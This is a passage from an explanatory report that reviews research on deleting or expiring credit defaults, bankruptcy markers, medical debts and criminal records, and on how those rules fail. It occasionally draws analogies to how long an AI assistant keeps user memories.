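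Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, found that people with deleted defaults borrowed 46% more relative to people without defaults. That figure alone doesn't show that the policy succeeded, because it would also rise if people without defaults borrowed less. To measure the two effects separately, the researchers needed a group whose prospects had not changed.

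The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict whether each borrower would default on a bank loan, once with the deleted records and once without them. The difference between the two predictions shows how much the deletion should have changed a bank's opinion of that person. For some people the prediction hardly changed, often because banks could still see many other bad marks against them. The researchers used this group as the baseline and compared its borrowing with that of people whose predicted risk changed by at least 15%.

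| Predicted risk after the deletion | Share of borrowers | Average change in new borrowing over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by 15% or more | 53% | Down 6.4% |
| Changed by less than 15% | 32% | None (baseline) |
| Fell by 15% or more | 16% | Up 11.8% |

The average winner borrowed about 17,000 pesos more, and the average loser about 14,000 less. But there were 2.1 million losers and only about 600,000 winners, so their combined borrowing fell by 3.5%, or roughly $40 million in six months. It fell because lending to the average borrower in this market had come to look riskier. If banks had only divided a fixed amount of lending differently, the total would have stayed the same.

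Interest rates support the same conclusion. After the deletion, the median rate on small consumer loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%, which adds about $53 a year to the cost of borrowing $1,000. By the fourth quarter afterwards, it had reached almost 35%. Rates on large loans did not change. The data did not include interest rates for individual borrowers, but people without defaults probably paid much of the increase because they received most of the new loans.

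Deleting the defaults hurt poorer people who had always paid on time the most, because a bank that cannot see an unpaid store card cannot tell its owner from a reliable borrower with the same modest income and small loans. Only about a quarter of the people who gained most or lost most came from well-off backgrounds, compared with over 60% of those whose predicted risk rose only slightly. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, concluded in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". This is true of poorer borrowers as a group, although the people whose defaults were deleted mostly gained.

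The result assumes that the policy did not affect the baseline group. Liberman and colleagues tested this by comparing people just below the 2.5 million peso limit with people just above it, whose records stayed. They found no difference within the baseline group. It is less certain that the policy did harm overall. In the researchers' model, it did if lenders charge roughly what loans cost them. If lenders charge far more, and especially if they overcharge people with defaults, the gains to those people can cancel out the losses. The model leaves out any benefits outside the credit market, such as jobs.

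Chile's deletion probably made the pooling worse than ordinary expiry would have, because it removed recent defaults along with old ones, for a fifth of adults at once. Under the American seven-year rule, records expire gradually, after losing some of their predictive value, so lenders have much less lost information to make up for. The Chilean figures are therefore better evidence about amnesties or very short retention periods than about a limit of several years. Colombia also erased past defaults by law. Colombians with clean records then borrowed less and changed banks less often, according to the summary in *Entrepreneurship and Information on Past Failures* (Cahn, Girotti and Landier, 2017).

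### French bankers who could still look

The French central bank used to put a code next to the name of any company manager whose firm had gone into liquidation within the past three years. Bankers saw the code, 040 for a single liquidation, on the first page they opened. In September 2013, the government abolished the code for managers with only one liquidation. More than 140,000 managers lost it on the same day, and the central bank wrote to tell them. Fleur Pellerin, the minister responsible, said they would be treated "with the same respect as any new entrepreneur".

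Some of these managers had carried the code for one year, some for two, and earlier ones for the full three. Cahn and colleagues compared how often each group started a new business, counting from the date of the failure. In each group, new businesses became more common soon after the code disappeared. Managers with a second company still trading also borrowed more for it, and the code had affected the interest rates they paid.

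Bankers could still find out about the liquidation from the commercial courts' website or from another page of the same database, which cost a few euros to open. The reform even extended that page's history of past posts from three years to five. Having to spend a few euros and a little effort was enough to change lending decisions. The low cost also limits the harm to everyone else, because an entrepreneur who has never failed can prove it for the same few euros. Chileans with clean records had no similar way to show that none of the debts deleted from the bureaus' files were theirs.

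The code carried a stigma, but it also gave banks real information about risk. Banks had given it the most weight when a manager had failed in the same industry as the new business, in a stable industry where bad luck was a less likely explanation, or in a field where individual talent matters. The businesses that these managers started after the reform were also more likely to default, so hiding the code let some weaker businesses start. It is less clear that hiding it was a mistake, because Cahn and colleagues do not weigh those failures against the value of the new firms that survived.

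A later paper, *Access to Bank Credit after Emerging from Corporate Bankruptcy* (Zapha, 2023), found a similar but modest effect for companies rather than managers. It studied small and medium-sized French firms that had agreed a plan with a court to repay their debts. The central bank automatically rated these firms as risky for three years if they had sought protection before becoming insolvent, and for five years if they had become insolvent first. Zapha compared about 1,000 firms in the three-year group with 6,000 in the five-year group, around the three-year mark.

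Firms that lost the risky rating had 1.7% more bank credit than they would otherwise have had. Since they were all paying off old debts, their borrowing still shrank, but by about 0.7% a quarter instead of 2.4%. They were two percentage points more likely to start borrowing from a new bank. Their investment rate rose from 3.1% to 3.6%, but employment, sales and profit margins did not change significantly over the year that Zapha could observe. The extra credit came from new banks and from those that knew the firm least well, presumably because a bank that already knows a customer has less use for a rating.

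Some managers affected by the 2013 reform may have started businesses because the letter they received encouraged them, rather than because banks had become more willing to lend. Zapha's study also helps separate these explanations. Most of its firms moved to a neutral rating, and the central bank does not notify firms of that change, so their extra credit more likely came from a change in the banks' behaviour.

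The French evidence suggests that, for user memory, where an item is stored matters as well as whether it still exists. Deleting "short of money" from a memory summary while leaving the old chats searchable would be similar to removing the code from the first page. However, the French reform worked because bankers did not bother to look further. An assistant can search old chats in seconds, so deleting the item only from the summary may protect the user much less.

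### Medical debts that predicted almost nothing

In April 2023, the three national US credit bureaus finished removing medical debts under $500 from credit reports. In *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied 272,490 people who had at least one medical debt on file the year before. They compared people whose largest medical debt had been just under $500 with people whose largest had been just over $500. The two groups were similar in income, age and sex, but the change cleared all medical debts from the first group's reports. People in the second group still had at least one on file, unless it had been removed for another reason.

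The deletion reduced the average number of medical debts on a report by 61%. It had no detectable effect on people's balances, new accounts, missed payments, bankruptcies or use of payday loans after one year or two. The margin of error rules out a rise of more than 5% in total balances, but not a rise of up to 17% in new accounts or a fall of a third in bankruptcies. The study also found no effect on credit scores, but it used VantageScore, which had stopped counting medical debt three months earlier. FICO, the score lenders use most, still counted it.

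The researchers then tested whether medical debts had helped lenders predict default. They trained a model to predict serious default from 48 facts about each borrower, then trained it again without the medical debts. The two versions performed almost identically, and the medical debts were about as useful to the model as random numbers. Many medical debts are errors, or bills that an insurer should have paid. Medical debts over $500, which the overturned federal regulation would have removed, were similarly unhelpful for prediction. Thirty senators complained that keeping these debts on reports blocks working families from credit. Duarte and colleagues expect that removing them would have made little difference, though for the larger debts they have only the model's predictions, not an actual deletion to study.

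An earlier trial seems to contradict this. In *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief*, Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues (2024) cancelled people's medical debts at random. Credit scores rose by nearly 14 points among people whose reports showed only medical debts in collection, whereas Duarte and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than about 9 points for similar people. The results most likely differ because the trial took place while VantageScore still counted medical debts, often grouping them with other unpaid bills that do predict default.

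If deleted information has no predictive value, deleting it should not harm anyone else. In the 2025 version of their study, Duarte and colleagues tested this by following people whose predicted risk rose slightly because of the deletion, and found no evidence that they became worse off. The contrast with Chile suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the better a record predicts default, the more its removal helps the person it describes and harms others who look similar.

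A record that doesn't improve predictions can still harm individuals. Among low-income borrowers with short credit histories, including medical debts changed the model's predictions without improving them, because the model had little other data about them. Similarly, when an assistant knows only a few things about a new user, an old item could change its answers without improving them. Its developer could run the same kind of test by removing old items from user memory and checking whether the answers get worse.

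### Behaviour while people wait

In Elul and Gottardi's model, expiry weakens people's reasons to avoid a first default but strengthens their reasons to avoid another once the record of the first is gone. Musto suggested two possible effects, though he had no data on either. People who have already gone bankrupt may be especially careful in the years before the record expires, so that their report is otherwise clean when it does. But people who know the record will expire may be more willing to file for bankruptcy in the first place.

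The limited evidence suggests that the effects are small. In the US, Chapter 13 filers did not start to diverge from Chapter 7 filers before the seven-year mark, as they should have if people changed their behaviour as it approached. In Sweden, many people put off applying for loans until their last default had gone, which is sensible and harms nobody. The share of Swedes with a new default fell slightly after the period became shorter. But the period was cut by only six months, and Bos and Nakamura doubted that many people had heard of the change, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a country cut its period from seven years to one.

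Within three years of the deletion in Chile, the number of people with reported defaults was almost back to its old level. Some borrowers may have defaulted because they expected another deletion, since Congress had passed a similar one in 2002. But new defaults would have accumulated in any case, and Liberman and colleagues did not try to separate the two causes.

If expiry does encourage default, that is a real drawback of keeping debts on record for a shorter period. Forgetting most of what an assistant infers has no obvious equivalent drawback. People don't run short of money because an assistant will forget it in a year, and they can't change their behaviour in the hope that an inference will expire if they don't know it exists.

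## What happens when criminal records are sealed?

A criminal record is usually a bigger obstacle to getting work than a bankruptcy, whose removal from Americans' credit reports barely affected whether they had a job. Employers tell researchers that they are reluctant to hire people with criminal records, and applicants who admit to having one get fewer replies. People in Michigan and California who applied for relief earned more afterwards. But when records dropped out of view automatically, employment mostly stayed the same, and a randomised trial reported in 2026 found no improvement even among people who had applied.

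### Gains among people who applied

In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr followed people in Michigan who had persuaded a judge to set aside a conviction. Michigan calls this expungement, but it is a form of sealing. Within a year, these people's wages were on average more than 22% higher than their earlier wage trend predicted. Most of the gain came from unemployed people finding work and people with very little work finding steadier or better-paid jobs. Only about 4% of the group had a new conviction within five years, and the group's crime rate compared well with that of the general population.

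However, only 6.5% of eligible people got their records sealed within five years of becoming eligible. At the time, applicants had to wait five years after sentencing or release, assemble the paperwork and convince a judge. People who manage this are probably more settled and better organised than people who don't. Their low rate of reoffending suggests that Michigan took little risk in sealing their records, but it doesn't suggest that sealing stopped anyone from reoffending.

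Prescott, Starr and two colleagues later surveyed 1,439 people who had applied for or received expungement in Michigan. The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for automatic sealing, reports in *New Research on the Impacts of Expanding Petition-Based Relief in Michigan* that 69% said they wanted expungement to find a job or pursue a promotion. Some of these people might have found better work that year even without expungement.

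*Unmarked?* (Selbin, McCrary and Epstein, 2018) found similar gains among clients of a free legal clinic in Oakland, California. The clinic mostly asked courts to dismiss old convictions or reduce felonies to misdemeanours, which changes a record without hiding it. The researchers obtained Social Security Administration earnings data for a random sample of several hundred clients. They divided the clients into four groups by date and compared people the clinic had already helped with people it had not yet helped. Everyone in the comparison eventually sought relief, which removes much of the difference between people who apply and people who never do.

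The comparison is weaker on timing, because clients tended to come to the clinic after a period of unusually low earnings. Suppose a woman who normally earns $24,000 loses some shifts, earns $16,000, goes to the clinic and is back at $24,000 the next year. Her earnings have risen by 50%, even if the change to her record made no difference. Comparing earlier clients with later ones may even exaggerate the gain, because some of the later clients' earnings were probably falling while the earlier clients' were recovering. Selbin and colleagues adjusted for selection and for changes in the economy, but when people choose when to apply, it is hard to separate the effect of changing their records from a recovery that would have happened anyway. All three researchers also came from the law school affiliated with the clinic.

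### Records that disappeared on their own

*Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this problem by studying people who had not applied to have their records removed. It links criminal records to individual employment data and examines three rules that remove old records on a date the person does not choose. City Journal's *A Clean Slate to What Effect* describes all three rules.

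The first is the federal seven-year limit on reporting arrests and charges that did not lead to a conviction. Agan and colleagues looked at people whose reports became completely clear at that point and found no evidence that they became more likely to have any income from formal employment.

Maryland applies the same seven-year limit to convictions, for jobs that pay less than $20,000. Maryland's was the only one of the three tests that covered convictions, and it showed no detectable improvement in average employment either.

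The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* describes the third test, which used Pennsylvania's Clean Slate law. The law automatically seals cases that ended without a conviction. The state sealed these records between June 2019 and June 2020 but at first left out people who owed court fines and fees, who became the comparison group. The data went back only to 2008, so the researchers limited the test to people aged 18 to 25, whose whole adult history they could see. Wages and employment did not differ significantly between the two groups. The court data ended in April 2018, so the test could not measure the effect of sealing a case within its first year.

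Gig work, such as driving for Uber or delivering for DoorDash, was an exception in Pennsylvania. It rose slightly after sealing, particularly among people with more recent charges, though the result was only marginally significant. There were also signs that sealing recent records helped Black people. The National Bureau of Economic Research released the paper. Jim Greiner, who directs the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, said in Proof Over Precedent's *Study Exposes Complex Criminal Record Clearing Process* (2026) that, as far as he knew, it was still a draft as of May 2026.

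New Zealand automatically conceals people's convictions once they have gone at least seven years without being sentenced again. In *Leaving the Past Behind*, Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum used court data to identify people who had reached that point. They found no relevant effect on whether people got work, according to *Are clean slates for criminals working?*, an article from Auckland University of Technology. But monthly earnings rose, and they rose more for people who stayed longer with one company.

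Another study, by Onal, used monthly survey data from 2010 to 2021 to compare four states that had begun automatic expungement with the rest of the country. Pennsylvania had its Clean Slate law, while Illinois, New York and New Jersey were clearing cannabis records. The US Department of Labor's *Effects of automatic criminal record expungements on employment (Onal, 2022)* reviews the results for White people aged 25 to 64 with no college education. Their employment did not change significantly, whichever of the four states Onal left out of the analysis. The Department rated the evidence as moderate, its usual rating for a sound study without random assignment.

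This design could easily miss a real benefit, because the survey covers everyone in the group and most of them had no record to clear. If a state sealed the records of one person in twenty, and each became 10 percentage points more likely to have a job, employment in the whole group would rise by only half a percentage point. A null result here is therefore much weaker evidence that sealing doesn't help than a null result from a study of people whose own records were sealed.

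### A randomised trial in Kansas

The best test of whether applicants benefit is *The Final Stage Reentry Project* (2026), a trial that Greiner's lab ran with Kansas Legal Services, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes. Researchers cannot ask judges to grant and refuse expungement at random, but applying in Kansas is so difficult that the outcome largely depends on having a lawyer. One form, filled in years after the arrest, has a field for the arresting officer's badge number.

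Between July 2020 and July 2022, the researchers randomly offered people who had asked for help either a lawyer or self-help materials with a short consultation. Within two years, 83% of those offered a lawyer had obtained an expungement, compared with 9% of the others. Expungement in Kansas closes the record of a conviction to employers and landlords but not to the police.

The researchers could then estimate the effect of sealing from the difference between the groups:

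effect = (average outcome with a lawyer − average outcome with self-help) ÷ (0.83 − 0.09)

For example, if three more people per hundred found jobs in the group with lawyers than in the group without, the estimated effect of sealing would be 3 ÷ 0.74, or about four more people per hundred. This assumes the lawyers affected employment only by getting records sealed. Everyone in the trial wanted an expungement, so motivation cannot explain a difference between the groups.

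People whose records were sealed became more hopeful. The share who said that their record put them off applying for a new job fell by about 5 percentage points, and the share who said the same about housing fell by about 3.5. Greiner doubted that the result for jobs would survive a correction for the number of outcomes they had tested. In any case, people did not apply for significantly more jobs or homes, and nothing else measurably improved. These are the largest improvements the results leave room for, as the team explained in Proof Over Precedent's *Expungement Expectations vs. Reality in Employment* (2026) and Proof Over Precedent's *Will Clearing a Criminal Record Lead to Happiness (and Housing)?* (2026):

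| Outcome over two years | Largest improvement the data allow |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | A fall of about 4.5 percentage points |
| Full-time employment | A rise of about 2.3 points |
| Applications for new jobs | A rise of about 2.4 points |
| Housing measures, such as moves and missed rent | A change of 1 to 3 points |
| Wages | Too uncertain to say |

The Kansas trial had only 348 participants, and their incomes varied so much that it cannot rule out a wage gain as large as Michigan's. The Michigan gain came largely from people with little or no work, and the Kansas trial included few of them because most participants had a job when they enrolled. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a general improvement in applicants' lives than against a benefit for those who are out of work. The researchers plan to follow all participants for five years, which may make the estimate of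 the wage effect more precise.

### Why the results differ

Self-selection is the most likely reason the Michigan and California gains look so large. Both studies followed people who had chosen when to apply, often with a job in mind or after a bad spell. Studies that removed that choice, through random assignment or a date fixed in law, found no gain in employment. The type of record may also matter, because Agan and colleagues mostly studied cases without a conviction, which may worry employers less. But the studies in Maryland, New Zealand and Kansas all covered convictions and also found no gain in employment.

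Self-selection does not explain why sealing does so little. Agan and colleagues suggest a "scarring" effect, in which an arrest or a charge disrupts a person's work early on and leaves gaps on their CV that outlast the record. The gig result fits this explanation, because gig companies tend to check for a criminal record but not for a work history. *Job Sorting and the Labor Market Effects of a Criminal Record*, by Hjalmarsson, Lindquist and colleagues, reports compatible evidence from Sweden, where a record pushed people out of firms that rarely hire anyone with a record and into firms that do, and lowered monthly earnings at both. Someone who has spent years at a firm that hires people with records may not move when their own record is sealed.

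Most people in the Kansas trial had to wait three or five years after finishing prison, probation and parole before they could apply. By then they had usually found an employer and a landlord willing to accept them. Marilyn Harp, the former head of Kansas Legal Services, said that clients often feel grateful to the employer who took a chance on them, which may be one reason they stay. The researchers think the long wait is a plausible cause but have no direct evidence for this.

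Delay cannot explain why the results differ from Michigan's, because people there had also waited at least five years. It is a reason to expect small effects everywhere, though two of the studies found large ones partly because of self-selection. If delay is the problem, keeping user memories for a long time would cause the same problem. Suppose an assistant used the note "short of money" to decide which loans to advertise to the man. Deleting the note after seven years would not undo a loan he took out in the second year.

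Another possibility is that people do not know their records have been cleared. In *Paper Prisons' Digital Juneteenth Pre-Pilot* (2026), Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that when relief is automatic, someone who has stopped applying for good jobs has no reason to start again if nobody tells him his record has been cleared. Interviews described in the Clean Slate Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate* suggest that this kind of uncertainty does hold people back. In Santa Clara County, California, Chien's team emailed 63 people whose records the state had already cleared. Fifty of the emails arrived, and 42% of those received a reply. Chien does not treat this as evidence about jobs, and is planning randomised trials of notification.

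Automatic sealing may well have less effect because people don't know their records have been sealed, but that can't explain the Kansas result. People there had a lawyer working on their case and grew more optimistic, yet did not apply for more jobs. Not knowing would matter less with an AI assistant. A person with a sealed record has to apply for something before he can benefit, but an assistant that no longer has the "short of money" note can give the man a better answer the next time he asks about a holiday, even if he doesn't know the note is gone.

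Surviving copies of records probably explain part of the pattern too. In Kansas, some prison stays remained on file after the convictions behind them had disappeared. But gig companies rely on commercial background checks, so the gain in gig work suggests that the sealing in Pennsylvania affected at least some of those checks.

The evidence for blaming the pandemic is weaker. Pennsylvania sealed its records just before and during the first months of Covid-19, and the Kansas study enrolled its first participants in July 2020. Both groups in each study lived through the pandemic, so it should not have created a false difference between them. It may, however, have hidden a real difference by making everyone cautious about changing jobs. This is less of a problem for the seven-year limits, because people reach seven years at different times.

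### Reoffending, housing and peace of mind

In the Kansas trial, 98% of people said they applied because their record did not reflect who they were now. The next most common reason, given by 84%, was to get better work. Sealing had no measurable effect on how satisfied, happy or in control of their lives they felt, although Harp said that clients very often describe a cloud lifting. The researchers admit that their questions may have been too crude to detect a change, since they found no established survey on the subject and wrote their own. Another possible explanation is that people get used to improvements and stop noticing them.

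Reoffending did not change either. For supporters that is mildly encouraging, because one objection to sealing is that it might put the public at risk. An earlier experiment, *Criminal records versus rehabilitation and expungement*, randomly assigned 341 people who had committed less harmful offences to either a simple caution or a 16-week rehabilitation programme that ended in automatic expungement. The two groups did not differ significantly in later crime. An adjustment for dropouts suggested that people who finished the programme committed fewer and less harmful crimes. That adjustment usually enlarges both the estimate and its margin of error, so the unadjusted result deserves more weight. The trial also cannot separate the effect of expungement from that of the rehabilitation.

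Evidence from Sweden shows the effects of publishing records rather than sealing them. The country's first online criminal database let anyone search, for free and anonymously, for people who had faced criminal charges. One essay in *Wages and their impact on individuals, households and firms* (2025), a Swedish dissertation, compared people whom the database identified with people it left out because their charges came before a cut-off date. Being listed reduced earnings but had no significant effect on employment or reoffending overall, although some groups fared considerably worse. Publishing a record evidently does harm, but hiding the same record several years later might not reverse that harm.

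### How supporters respond

The Clean Slate Initiative, a partner in the research by Agan and colleagues, publicised the disappointing result. It says the Pennsylvania test covered only the earliest version of the law, with no convictions and no very recent cases. These are fair criticisms of that one test, and the initiative has promised to fund studies of newer laws, of notification and of whether background-check companies delete the right records. However, New Zealand's automatic concealment does cover convictions, and it did not help people find work.

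Other arguments for the laws rely on the older findings. The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Intent and Impact of Clean Slate Policies* cites the 22% wage gain in Michigan, which was measured among people who applied to have their records sealed. Brookings wrote in April 2026 that sealing laws "improve employment outcomes" but did not discuss the studies that found otherwise. Current evidence does not support so strong a claim about automatic sealing.

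The Kansas trial is hard to dismiss as partisan because its funding came from the US Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, along with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the Charles Koch Foundation. Several of the researchers had hoped for a different result and still favour sealing. Patricia Gantzert, one of the lab's data analysts, asked whether anyone has shown that society gains from making people wait so long. Greiner is less sure, since the public has an interest in seeing whom the courts convict and how they treat those people.

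The researchers suggest sealing records sooner, which might prevent some of the early damage but would also take more useful information away from employers. In data from Bexar County, Texas, Agan and colleagues found that a recent record, even without a conviction, strongly predicted another criminal case within five years. But six years after the event, people with a record were no more likely to commit a crime than a random member of the population.

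Employers who cannot see recent records may also judge applicants by the groups they belong to, much as Chilean banks did with borrowers. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about convictions at the start of an application. Doleac and Hansen found that these laws made young, low-skilled Black men 5.1% less likely to have a job, probably because some employers assumed that they had a record. Ban-the-box laws hide every conviction at first, including recent ones, so the effect of sealing only older convictions should be smaller.

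## How are expiry laws evaded, and how often do they fail?

Expiry laws fail in four main ways. States overlook records they should have sealed. Private companies keep selling copies of records after a state seals them. Debt collectors sometimes report a false date for an old debt, which keeps it on a credit report longer. And employers who can no longer see an applicant's record may guess whether he has one.

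Published failure rates range from about 2% to over 90%, largely because researchers have counted different things. By the best estimate, automatic sealing hides about two-thirds of the records it should for cases that ended without a conviction. That is roughly ten times the share of eligible people in Michigan who got a record sealed by petition.

### Records that the state never sealed

Pennsylvania began sealing records automatically in mid-2019 and sealed more than thirty million within about a year. For *Criminal Justice Record Clearing*, Greiner, Stubenberg and Danser checked what the courts' public website still showed in early 2022 for four western counties, including Pittsburgh's. They wrote a program that applied the sealing law to each charge and found about 200,000 that appeared to qualify for sealing but that anyone could still look up.

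Many of the problems came from old records. Over 100,000 charges in closed cases had no outcome on file, and almost all dated from before 2007, when the state finished moving its county courts onto a single computer system. In the Pittsburgh county, tens of thousands of charges had the outcome "Migrated Disposition", which presumably meant only that someone had moved the entry from an older database. A program that looks for "dismissed" or "not guilty" will miss both kinds of charges.

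Greiner and colleagues left charges with unclear outcomes out of their conservative count, so the true number of missed records may be higher. But they also had to make assumptions where the data were vague, so some of the 200,000 may not have qualified. Old data cannot fully explain the missed records, because recent charges with a clearly recorded dismissal or acquittal were also still online.

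They also blame the law's complicated conditions about later convictions and unpaid compensation, because each condition requires more data that may be missing.

In the summer of 2024, five years after automatic sealing began, Colleen Chien again looked up 400 of the Pennsylvania records that had ended without a conviction. She found that 48% were still visible (Chien 2025, *Clean Slate, Dirty Data*).

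Utah's courts all use one computer system, so the state could identify eligible cases fairly easily. It had more trouble with the police's separate records, which a court order does not remove. Each order goes to the state's Bureau of Criminal Identification, which has to find the matching entry in its own files. A Utah official quoted in *Algorithmic Justice*, by Chen, Lageson and Adams, said that the computer could match only 14% or 15% of orders automatically. Staff had to research the rest by hand, check the FBI's record, and then notify the local police. New staff needed about six months of training.

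KUER (2024) reported that the courts had sent the bureau more than 450,000 records in the two years to February 2024, and that 312,000 were still waiting to be processed. Local police had backlogs too. In Salt Lake City, about 66,000 automatic cases were waiting in August 2023, but the police had cleared 69,000 by the following August, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2024).

A Utah legislator proposed that the courts stop sending new cases for three years, but the legislature settled on a shorter pause. Under the Utah Legislature's *Request for automatic expungement of a case*, anyone whose case the courts had not identified by October 2024 had to request expungement with a form until automatic relief restarted in January 2026. For those fifteen months, Utah went back to helping only people who applied, although a form is much easier than a full petition. On its *Auto Expungements* page,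 the Utah Bureau of Criminal Identification says it receives too many orders to tell people when their charges will disappear.

Connecticut passed its law in 2021 and expected about 80,000 people to benefit at first. By March 2024 only 13,600 had, and people with more serious records were the most likely to still be waiting. Officials blamed outdated technology and unsettled legal questions. A Connecticut corrections official told Chen and colleagues that the department had brought programmers back from retirement because its system was so old. The state hired a contractor in October 2024 to speed up the work.

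Delays like these can end. *Delaware accelerates criminal expungements but some don't know if records are cleared* (Hill, 2026) reports that the state had cleared records of close to 280,000 low-level crimes by October 2026, though some people there still cannot tell whether their own records have been cleared.

Records therefore often wait to be processed after their legal end date. This matters for the employment studies in the previous section, because a person whose record is legally due for sealing may not have a sealed record yet. Chen and colleagues suggest that poor implementation may partly explain why researchers have found so little benefit. It cannot explain the result of the Kansas trial, because the researchers there knew whose records the courts had closed.

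### Copies that background-check companies keep

Employers usually buy reports from companies that collect court data in bulk rather than look at court files themselves. A company that copied a record in 2018 may still have it after the state seals the original in 2020.

To find out how often sealed records reach employers, Chien obtained about 200,000 anonymous background checks that one such company had run in 2017, early 2018 and the first half of 2021, mostly on people applying for gig work. She picked five states that automatically restrict cases ending in acquittal or dismissal and had enough data to study. She turned each state's law into a set of rules and counted how often the company had reported a record those rules should have hidden. She did the same for six states without such laws, to see how often these records appear when nobody has to hide them.

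| State | Share showing a record that the law should have hidden |
|---|---|
| South Carolina | 0.1% |
| Connecticut | 1.3% |
| New York | 1.6% |
| Pennsylvania (share of charges) | 2.2% |
| Nebraska | 5.3% |
| Six states without such a law | About 35% would have been hidden |

The average for the five states was about 2%. That sounds like near-perfect compliance, but most applicants never had a dismissed case to hide. A better measure is how many of the records that should have disappeared did so, and Chien could estimate this for Pennsylvania and Nebraska, where she had enough records from before and after the rule changed:

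share cleared = 1 − (share showing such records after the change ÷ share before)

In Pennsylvania the share fell from 7.2% to 2.1%, which gives a clearance rate of 71%, and in Nebraska it fell from 16.0% to 5.3%, which gives 67%. The "two-thirds or more" in Chien's article is based on these two states alone and assumes that the people in the later data had about as many dismissed cases as the people in the earlier data. Nobody can check this directly, because successfully hidden records do not appear in the data.

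The before-and-after figures are more convincing than the comparison with the six other states. Pennsylvania and Nebraska had rates far below 35% even before their rules changed, so the two groups must differ in something besides their sealing laws.

Several features of the sample probably make the laws look more effective than they are in general. All the checks came from one company, which was willing to let a researcher examine its work. Chien also studied only cases without a conviction, which have the simplest rules and had been subject to automatic sealing the longest. She expects more failures as states move on to convictions, which have waiting periods and exclusions. However, her rules left out some narrow exceptions, such as Nebraska's for people facing a current prosecution or running for public office, so a few of the apparent failures may have been lawful.

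Because the checks were anonymous, Chien could not tell whether the company or the state had caused a failure. Her second look at the 400 Pennsylvania records suggests that the state was at least partly responsible. Messy data probably contributed too, since courts had entered the same outcome in dozens of ways, including "Dismisse", "dismissed — loe" and "dismissed — lop". South Carolina had almost no failures. Its lower courts clear their own cases without waiting for an order from a higher court, but its system is also smaller and has tidier data, so the procedure may not be the reason.

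A single missed record can undo much of a person's benefit, because an employer who sees one old charge on an otherwise empty report may react much as they would to three. If the laws had worked perfectly, 66% of the people they helped in Pennsylvania and 47% in Nebraska would have had nothing left on their reports.

### Why another study found errors in most reports

Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart found a much higher error rate. They obtained the official criminal histories of 101 people in New Jersey, which the state links to each person by fingerprints. They then bought a report on each person from a regulated background-check company and looked them up on an unregulated "people search" website.

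According to Chien, 60% of the regulated reports and 50% of the unregulated ones included at least one charge that was not on the person's official record, and 90% and 92%, respectively, were missing at least one charge. The University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out* describes a man with two drug convictions from decades earlier who had been wrongly linked to another man's record, which included attempted murder. Private companies mostly match people by name and date of birth, and he had once used an alias similar to the other man's.

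The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Chien counted only records that a sealing law should have hidden. Lageson and Stewart counted any mismatch between a report and the official file, including charges that belonged to a stranger. Chien had no official files to compare and so could not detect those charges. Lageson and Stewart may also have counted some correct omissions as errors, because a regulated company has to leave out most arrests over seven years old, even if the state still has the charges on file.

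The studies also covered different people. Everyone in the New Jersey sample had at least one previous charge, as Accurso points out in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives and Costing Billions*, but many of the gig applicants had none. A longer record leaves more chances for a mistake. If each of ten charges on a report had an independent 9% chance of belonging to someone else, about 61% of such reports (1 − 0.91¹⁰) would contain at least one such error.

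Chien's estimate is more relevant to whether expired records stay hidden. A survey of people who had obtained expungements in Michigan falls between the two. One in ten said that an expunged conviction had definitely appeared on a later background check, and another 47% were not sure.

Lageson and Stewart's results show the risk of a company combining data from many sources. Deleting the drug convictions would not have helped the man with the stranger's record, because the worst entries under his name belonged to someone else. An AI assistant on a shared family account could similarly store one person's illness or debts as another's.

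### Old debts with new dates

The most direct way to evade the seven-year limit on reporting debts is to lie about when the borrower fell behind. The borrower in the earlier example missed a payment on 1 March 2020, so his charge-off has to leave ordinary credit reports after 28 August 2027. Suppose a collector buys the debt in 2024 and tells the credit bureau that the borrower first fell behind on 1 June 2024. The bureau correctly adds 180 days and seven years to this false date, and keeps reporting the debt until 28 November 2031.

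People in the industry call this "re-aging". A collector may do it by accident, for example by carelessly entering the date it bought the account. But collectors also have a motive to do it on purpose, because a borrower who wants a mortgage is more likely to pay a debt that the lender can see.

The best-known enforcement case is the FTC's against NCO Group, then one of the largest collection firms in the United States. In 2004 the FTC alleged that NCO had given credit bureaus dates later than the real ones, which could keep debts on people's reports past the legal limit. NCO paid $1.5 million to settle, at the time the largest civil penalty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It also had to stop reporting false dates and monitor complaints so that it could correct errors quickly. In 2000 the FTC had brought a similar case against Performance Capital Management, which bought old debts. These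 cases show that re-aging happens, but nobody has measured how common it is.

Borrowers have trouble enforcing the rule themselves. They cannot sue a collector just for sending a bureau a false date, because Congress left enforcement of that duty to government agencies. They can sue the collector only if they dispute the entry through the bureau and the collector then fails to investigate properly. To dispute the entry, they have to notice that the date is wrong. In *Gillespie v. Equifax* (2007), borrowers complained that the copies of their files showed a "date of last activity", which did not make clear when an old account would expire. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, let them pursue the claim because the law requires bureaus to give people a clear and accurate copy of their file.

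Tying the clock to the borrower's missed payment was therefore not enough to prevent manipulation, because the lender or collector still reports the date. A rule for AI memory would have the same weakness if a company reworded an old note and gave it today's date. Keeping the original chat's date on every derived copy would at least make this easy to check.

### Guessing what the record would have said

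Even if every copy of a record disappears, employers may still judge an applicant by what they believe is common in the applicant's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

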